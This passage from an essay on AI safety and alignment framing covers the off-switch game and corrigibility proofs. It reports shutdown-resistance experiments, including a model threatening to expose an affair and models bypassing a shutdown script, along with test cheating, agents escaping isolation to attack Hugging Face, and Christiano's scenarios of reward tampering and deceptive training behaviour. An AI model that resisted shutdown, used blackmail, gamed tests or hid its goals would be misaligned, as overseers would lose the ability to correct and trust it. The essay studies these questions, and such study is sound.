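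A very uncertain robot does little useful work, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose system would. Their game also lasts for only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, look inside the box and then decide for itself.

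### When the machine's uncertainty is wrong

The robot calculates with its own probabilities, and nothing in the calculation checks whether they are reasonable. Suppose the owner errs 5% of the time, and that a programmer has mistakenly set the robot's starting probability of rubbish to 0.999. The box does contain letters, and the owner reaches for the switch. If the robot can still override her, it will ask how likely it is that she is right:

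(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

It concludes that she has almost certainly made a mistake and throws the letters away. If it had started from 0.9, it would have put the chance of letters at about 0.68 and stopped.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an error elsewhere in the program can do the same. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the kind of game in which a machine learns a person's reward by working with her.) In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. The robot's formula has a 10% chance of containing a plus where it needed a minus, in which case it scores the risky action as 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and then ignores her instruction to shut down.

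The robot has the wrong formula and meets the bad outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the human's average gain by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, she can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But this works only if the robot has to pass through a state where the instruction applies. When Carey adds a path that avoids that state, the faulty robot takes it and the human again loses on average.

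One proposal is to make the robot indifferent to shutdown. The robot would then leave its off switch alone if disabling it meant a small loss, but would disable it for a small gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. Indifference is an unreliable safeguard because such small differences decide whether the robot can be shut down.

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when something in the machine is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves a related guarantee under conditions that are also demanding, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed.

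Under Russell's remedy, designers therefore have to write a good enough prior (the probabilities the machine starts with) instead of the right objective. This is easier, because a prior that gives some weight to many possible preferences can still work despite mistakes that would ruin a single fixed objective. But a prior that rules out people's true preferences brings back the original problem. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The rest of the system must then have no reason to remove the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

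### Do language models have a reason to defer?

Developers do not build today's language models this way. In the rating method, the reward model gives each answer a single score, so an answer that half the raters love and half hate may get a middling one. The chat model has no explicit list of things people might want, with a probability for each, that it updates when somebody stops it. Developers can train it to ask before it does something drastic, and this may be well worth doing. But the model would then ask as the robot does without the calculation that made asking worthwhile, and we could not use the theorem to predict when it would keep asking.

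Researchers have to test by experiment whether a system will resist shutdown. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

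Thorstad does not find the resistance very surprising, because the models had been given a task and no reason for the interruption. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model protecting itself should have resisted more in that case. The resistance in these tests looks more like persistence with an assigned task, or confusion about conflicting instructions, than the self-preservation drive Omohundro described.

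Thorstad adds that no catastrophe was at stake in the maths test and that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. He is right that the test provides little evidence about extinction. But the result is less reassuring for everyday control, because a switch should work even when the operator phrases her request poorly. A clear instruction does not always work either, since o3's cheating on METR's programming tasks barely changed when the instructions forbade it.

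### Keeping the task small

Another reply is to avoid building systems that would resist correction. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others could improve the services themselves. Such a collection could be extremely capable without containing a single agent that pursues its own aims in the world. If one service went wrong, people could replace it as they replace other software.

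The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in 2022. They accept that someone may build an AI with long-term goals, but they think people will not face it unaided, because they will have AI systems with short-term goals to write their code, check their security and advise them. Barak and Edelman doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

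Their reason is that the world becomes unpredictable over long periods, so extra intelligence soon stops improving a long-term plan. Software and engineering designs can be judged on their own merits soon after they are finished, which also makes them easier to train for. They note that chief executives did not have the highest cognitive scores among the elite occupations in Swedish army tests. This is weak evidence about machines because it only compares abilities within the human range. A system with long-term goals also might not need a clever long-term plan if it could break into enough computers in a week.

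Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, answered that short-term training could produce unintended long-term goals. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it for good results. This also rewards code that hides problems, for example by altering logs or faking user reports. The company discovers some of the tampering months later and trains against it. The system might learn not to tamper, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. The second outcome requires it to care about what happens months later. Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40% if training methods stayed roughly the same, but called the figure a wild guess.

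He described a second route, in which a system that already has a long-term goal performs well in training so that training will not change that goal. A system with almost any long-term goal would have this reason to score well, so a good score would not reveal which goal it had. He gave this about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple measures would not fix. Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore a danger they had already been warned about, and that the deception would have to be extremely consistent to overturn the argument.

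The agents that companies have built since 2025 partly support both sides. Drexler was right that people mostly use them for bounded tasks. But the same general model does many of these tasks, often with the ability to run programs and reach other computers, so the neat separation between services has largely disappeared. Agents can also finish increasingly long tasks, although METR's latest figures for this are not robust.

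Giving an agent a bounded task also does not limit the means it will use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass an exercise. They could send one another messages, so what one agent learned could outlast its own run. Barak and Edelman can fairly reply that passing an exercise is a short-term goal, and that nothing in it suggests a plan for lasting power. The agents' interest in falsifying records resembles the first stage of Christiano's story, but there is no comparable evidence that later training turned such tampering into a long-term goal.

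Short tasks still help, especially if developers also limit what each run can access and what it can leave behind for the next. A system whose work ends in an hour has less reason to protect itself, and people get another chance to change it. But some customers will want an agent that can run for weeks, and competitors may sell them one.

### What present work carries over

The fifth premise, that work on present failures carries over to stronger systems, now needs a condition. A method carries over most reliably if it would still work against a system trying to defeat it.

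Better objectives pass this test in part. Replacing a label that predicts costs with one that measures illness needs no cooperation from the algorithm, and checking what a proxy leaves out should be useful at any level of capability because it makes a bad system less likely. But people usually find and fix such faults by releasing a system, measuring the harm and revising the objective, which works only if the system does not resist the revision. The improvement that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee when people keep updating an incomplete objective depends on the same condition.

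Retraining has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers repaired ten known failures, but they judged success by how the models behaved on tests. If a model behaved well to avoid being changed, its good score would mislead them. Audits that question a model have the same weakness. Reading a network's internals depends less on its cooperation, so this method is more likely to work on systems that resist correction, if researchers can make it reliable. AuditBench is useful practice because its models conceal their behaviour, although they do so because researchers trained them to, not as part of their own plan.

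Limits on access still constrain a system that resists correction, as long as it can't get around them. A machine with no outside connection can't break into a company through the internet, whatever its goals are. Records that the system can't alter and a shutdown mechanism that it can't reach also work regardless of its goals. A much stronger system might find a way past all of these limits, but a system that people merely trusted wouldn't need to.

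Work on corrigibility is the most closely connected to the long-term worry, and researchers can do it now on models that are too weak to do much if they resist. The maths-problem test took few resources, and other researchers soon found that clearer instructions changed its result. This work also has to come early, because people can find a wrong objective late and still fix it if the system accepts correction, but if a capable system has learned to resist, they may not be able to fix any other fault.

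## Whose objective counts, and which dangers the framing leaves out

So far, the test of an objective has been whether it serves the people responsible for the system, mostly the owners of a feed, the owner of a household robot or the company that trained a model. But a system can do exactly what its owner wants and harm everyone else. Its objective then passes the test, and the owner sees nothing to correct.

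*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute of this kind over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some members, and 40% of those wrongly matched were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon answered that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score a match must reach to be reported, lower than Amazon recommends for risky tasks. Dobbe and colleagues think Amazon judged the service by its design and its agreements with customers, while the ACLU judged it by whether it protected vulnerable people.

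Better engineering can't settle a dispute over whose objective counts. For example, suppose a police force gains 1 point from a correct match and loses 0.1 points from a false match, which wastes an officer's time. If we also count the harm to the person the police wrongly stop, the loss from a false match rises to 1 point.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches | Value to the police | Value with everyone's costs |
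|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 60 | 84.0 | 30 |
| High | 60 | 2 | 59.8 | 58 |

The police do best with the low threshold, so an objective that leads to it is well specified by their U. When the harm to everyone is included, the same choice loses 28 points. We cannot determine which column to use by testing the software.

### What a machine could be aligned with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into the technical question of how to get values into a machine and the normative question of which values to put there. He lists six things a machine could follow and finds a difficulty with each.

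| The machine does | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally |
| What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or intend harm |
| What my behaviour shows I prefer | People prefer some things that hurt them or others, and deprived people learn to want less |
| What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
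| What is objectively good for me | Stealing might be good for me |
| What it morally ought to do | People disagree about morality, and somebody has to choose |

Much technical research tries to get from the first row to the second. Gabriel favours the last row. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and program it.

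Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and load the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It may be harder to fit to rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. For example, a machine that loses 100 points for lying will still tell any lie that gains it more than 100.

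Russell's remedy, a machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour, doesn't avoid the question either. In a later paper also called *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty, where there is a standard that the machine has yet to learn, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on one. The robot with the box of old papers faced only uncertainty. But suppose the box belongs to two sisters, and one wants to keep the family letters and the other wants them burned. Even if the robot learned both preferences perfectly, it would have no agreed standard for choosing between them.

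Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give people affected by a system ways to object during its design, training and use, and to treat an objection as a sign that the specification may be wrong. This would help with harms that developers haven't noticed. It would not by itself settle the sisters' quarrel, because somebody would still need the authority to decide after hearing both sisters.

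The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote about AI safety policy in the journal *Science* in 2023. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a case against a narrowly technical approach and for studying AI within the social systems around it. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports the article's argument that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, so making AI safe includes reducing those risks. On this view, a face recognition system can be unsafe even if it does exactly what the police force using it wants.

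### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a reward function to a contract between a principal and an agent. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every possible state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so misspecification is normal and largely unavoidable.

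Contracts leave gaps, but they work because law and custom fill them. The box-moving robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined will knock over a vase in its way. A worker paid only to move boxes will walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for it, lose her reputation or feel ashamed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a machine will have to find out what the rules around it require, as a human worker does. They consider writing a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while carrying medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody will mind, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

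Developers can also draw practical advice from the comparison. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from work that is harder to measure, such as teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, the developers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less precisely than they could, so that a much cruder reward for cooperating with other drivers still has an effect.

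This account brings institutions into the framing by judging an objective against law and custom as well as the owner's wishes. Law and custom define many of the duties owners have to others, so this standard is more definite than the welfare of all "relevant humans". But it is only as good as the rules, and a government that writes its own surveillance law leaves no gap for a court to fill.

Economists cannot supply the missing standard either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the result that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on individuals' assessments of their own well-being. A society has to decide collectively which values to pursue, and some of its members will disagree with the decision.

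Some researchers are working on how to make that judgement fairly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that an assistant works well when it serves both its users and society, under principles that people endorse after deliberation. It describes efforts to gather such principles from representative samples of the public or from the communities AI affects most. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) assesses lists of principles for AI partly by fairness and consensus, using the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone it governs.

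The control framing does not settle whose objective counts. It offers no way to decide, for example, whether the police or the people they stop should set the threshold. This limits the framing but does not refute it, because whoever decides, whether a parliament or a company, still needs a machine that carries out the decision and that people can correct.

### Misuse and structural risk

Choosing the right objective would not remove every danger. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from a common division between accidents and misuse. Accidents can result from wrong objectives or wrongly learned goals. Misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. For example, a criminal could use autonomous navigation to send a flying bomb to its target, even though the navigation system is working correctly.

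Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a large war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

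AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If better data analysis let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis. A war could then begin without any AI system failing or taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

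One way to recognise structural risk is to ask whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved better. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a criminal who decided not to act would prevent a misuse. In a structural case, someone else would soon face the same pressure and make the same choice, so a remedy has to change the behaviour of many people together, for example through regulation or a treaty.

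Structural pressure can also lead to accidents. Uber's test car in Tempe did not recognise the woman it killed as a pedestrian, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that it detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

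This probably does not make the crash structural. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah takes "structural" to suggest that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The investigators blamed Uber, and although the pressure explains why the engineers took the risk, it does not excuse the company.

Success at controlling AI could also make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They think AGI with the wrong goals might take power from humanity. But AGI that reliably did what its operators wanted would let those operators take power themselves, which they could not do with AGI that ignored them.

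The trade-off is easy to write down. Let a be the chance that developers succeed in aligning AGI with its operators' goals, t the chance of catastrophe if they fail, and m the chance of a catastrophic misuse if they succeed. Then

risk = (1 − a) × t + a × m.

Suppose t is 30% and m is 10%. Raising a from 50% to 90% lowers the risk from 20% to 12%. If m were also 30%, raising a would not change the risk, and if m were higher than that, raising a would increase it. Alignment research therefore makes people safer only as long as operators are less dangerous than a misaligned machine would be.

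Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase misuse, though they don't think every method has to. A machine that followed principles against harming others, as in the last row of Gabriel's table, would refuse a dictator's orders. But a dictator who controlled the training could choose other principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that technical measures need the support of good governance. Competition adds to the problem. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that developers in a race might not properly apply even a complete solution to alignment, and that those who slow down to be careful may lose ground to those who don't.

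Defenders of the framing can accept all of this without giving up their claim about wrong objectives in opaque systems, since Russell himself treats misuse as a separate subject. But they can't claim that AI safety as a whole has this form, or that solving the control problem would make advanced AI safe.

### Control over what people hand to machines

Another criticism is that discussions of ever more powerful machines tend to overlook people's choice about what to let them control. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, argues that every story of AI catastrophe assumes a society in which people let algorithms make important decisions or give them direct access to resources such as a power grid. A system with a bad goal and no access could do little, so people could keep control by being careful about what they hand over, even if no one learns to specify objectives well.

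This is good advice for most uses of AI, and it doesn't require anyone to understand a network's internals. For example, a hospital can decide that a score may only prompt a doctor's review. But systems sometimes get access that nobody decided to give them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access when they did. As systems get better at finding such access, careful deployment depends more on what they try to do. Businesses may also feel unable to withhold access that their competitors grant.

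When control moves into institutions, the control problem remains, and people have a wider system to control. Dobbe and colleagues draw on safety engineering, where researchers treat safety as a property that emerges from machines, operators, managers and procedures together. They quote the engineers Leveson and Moses, who call safety "a control problem" and attribute accidents to a failure to enforce the right constraints. Uber's switched-off brake is a clear failure of this kind, although nobody had given the car a wrong objective. The wider idea covers more accidents, but it no longer explains them specifically by a wrong objective combined with an opaque learner.

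### Guardians, attention and money

Some critics object mainly to whom the framing benefits. An article in The Conversation argues that talk of alignment presents AI companies as protectors against rogue AI, even though they build the systems that may do the harm. It also argues that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, when that should be decided through public debate and democratic institutions.

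The framing is in one respect harder on companies than this suggests. If the danger comes from the objective and the training, it comes from the developers, who can't describe it as an outside threat. But they are also best placed to repair the fault, and may be the only ones with enough access to tell whether they have repaired it. The worry about power is therefore reasonable, and it supports giving outsiders access and legal authority.

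The Gradient essay also argues that what companies call alignment work is often product development. Training on human ratings makes a chatbot polite and useful, which is also what customers pay for, and the essay compares the method to a focus group. It argues that such training changes how a chatbot sounds but not the capabilities that people originally feared. Anthropic's 2025 experiment partly supports this, since such training repaired a model's behaviour only in casual chats.

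A method can help sell products and still be useful for safety, as good brakes are in cars. The Gradient's point is more useful as a warning about which work companies will neglect. They have much less reason to fix faults that customers never notice than faults that annoy them.

The charge about money and attention appears most fully in a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the effects of algorithms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think that speculation about AGI draws resources away from harms that people suffer now. They trace this to a style of calculation common among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one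 in a million. The expected gain is

10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000,000 lives,

which beats any project that saves a few thousand people today. Nobody has observed either number. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are personal judgements and that the method has no place for rights or dignity. They accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but think this breaks down once one kind of harm always outweighs the other.

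This is a strong argument against letting such calculations settle every priority. But the framing doesn't rely on them. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control of AI within their lifetime has enough reason to worry without counting future generations. And someone who treats a biased health algorithm as a failure of control is not dismissing present harms.

Whether AI safety work diverts money and attention from other problems is a separate, factual question. Loi and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. A large total is not evidence of diversion by itself, because the donors might not have funded those other problems otherwise. Scott Alexander guessed that they would have funded work on pandemics or nuclear war. Loi and colleagues also report that an Open Philanthropy programme placed a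 fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is better evidence, since senators have limited time, but it shows influence rather than diversion. Showing diversion would require knowing which subjects lost their place on the agenda.

Others complain that the word "safety" is being used too broadly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction, told the journalist Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' AI lend fairly need different names. He suspected that people who work on bias were broadening the word to end efforts to prevent extinction. Albergotti worried that a broad label would pull work on weapons into political quarrels about diversity, and compared it to asking the workplace safety agency to handle discrimination and carbon emissions too. Nelson replied that safety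 work had always had a broad meaning and that others were trying to narrow it.

If resources do move from present harms to future ones, that is a reason to change how people fund research and write laws. It would not show that the two kinds of harm have different causes, so this objection is about how people use the framing rather than whether it is true.

### Six problems under one name

Grietzer (2024) makes a similar complaint to Yudkowsky's about names, but more carefully. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, written for the AI Objectives Institute, lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem". The right-hand column below adds an example of each kind of failure, mostly from cases already described.

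| Problem | A failure of this kind |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a takeover by AI agents | A machine disables its off switch and seizes resources |
| Making AI's reasoning intelligible to people | Experts can't read an agent's goal from its parameters |
| Making AI good at problems as people specify them | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin |
| Having AI enhance human agency and not erode it | Operators lose skills that they no longer practise |
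| Getting advanced agents to learn what people value | A robot throws away family letters |
| Having AI lead to good long-term outcomes for society | Better tracking of submarines makes nuclear war more likely |

A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another. The health algorithm solved the problem its makers specified and still treated Black patients unfairly. An AI that kept people comfortable and made all their decisions might never seize power, but would leave them with no agency.

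Grietzer argues that anyone who speaks of a single problem assumes, often without saying so, that solving one of the six would take care of the rest. His main example is the view, which he associates with Russell's research centre at Berkeley in the late 2010s, that getting machines to learn human values is in effect necessary to avoid a takeover and sufficient for a good future.

He doubts that safe behaviour requires complete knowledge of anyone's values, since people treat their friends well without a full account of what their friends want. He also doubts that such knowledge would be enough, because a machine could understand human values perfectly without caring about them. He adds that companies now build products from a model, its training, its instructions, its interface and other software, and that what matters is how these behave together with their users. Asking whether the model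 alone has the right values may miss this.

One commenter on the essay defended the broad label by comparing it to "ethics", which covers both the moral beliefs of a particular people and rules for allocating donated organs. Nobody thinks those are one problem, but the word still narrows the subject. The commenter also pointed out that the six problems are connected, since understanding a system's reasoning makes a takeover easier to prevent. Another commenter agreed with most of the criticism but preferred to keep the word and use more specific terms for the parts.

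This defence works for the word "alignment", because a field's label doesn't have to imply a common solution. It gives less support to the claim that AI safety is one control problem, which implies that its parts share a structure. The click-maximising feed's wrong objective and the CoinRun agent's wrong goal already needed different repairs, and the six problems differ at least as much. Grietzer's list therefore refutes the idea that one remedy would solve them all. A narrower claim is still possible, that wrong objectives and opacity contribute to several of the six, if whoever makes it specifies which ones and how.

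Grietzer's own approach still needs machines that people can control. The AI Objectives Institute worries that companies will pass their pursuit of profit on to powerful AI, and Grietzer notes that they can do so only if the AI is at least minimally controllable. He therefore expects the outcome to depend on both technical safety and reform of the institutions that build and use AI. He also warns against looking only at present harms, because teaching a system to understand social situations may make it better at deceiving people.
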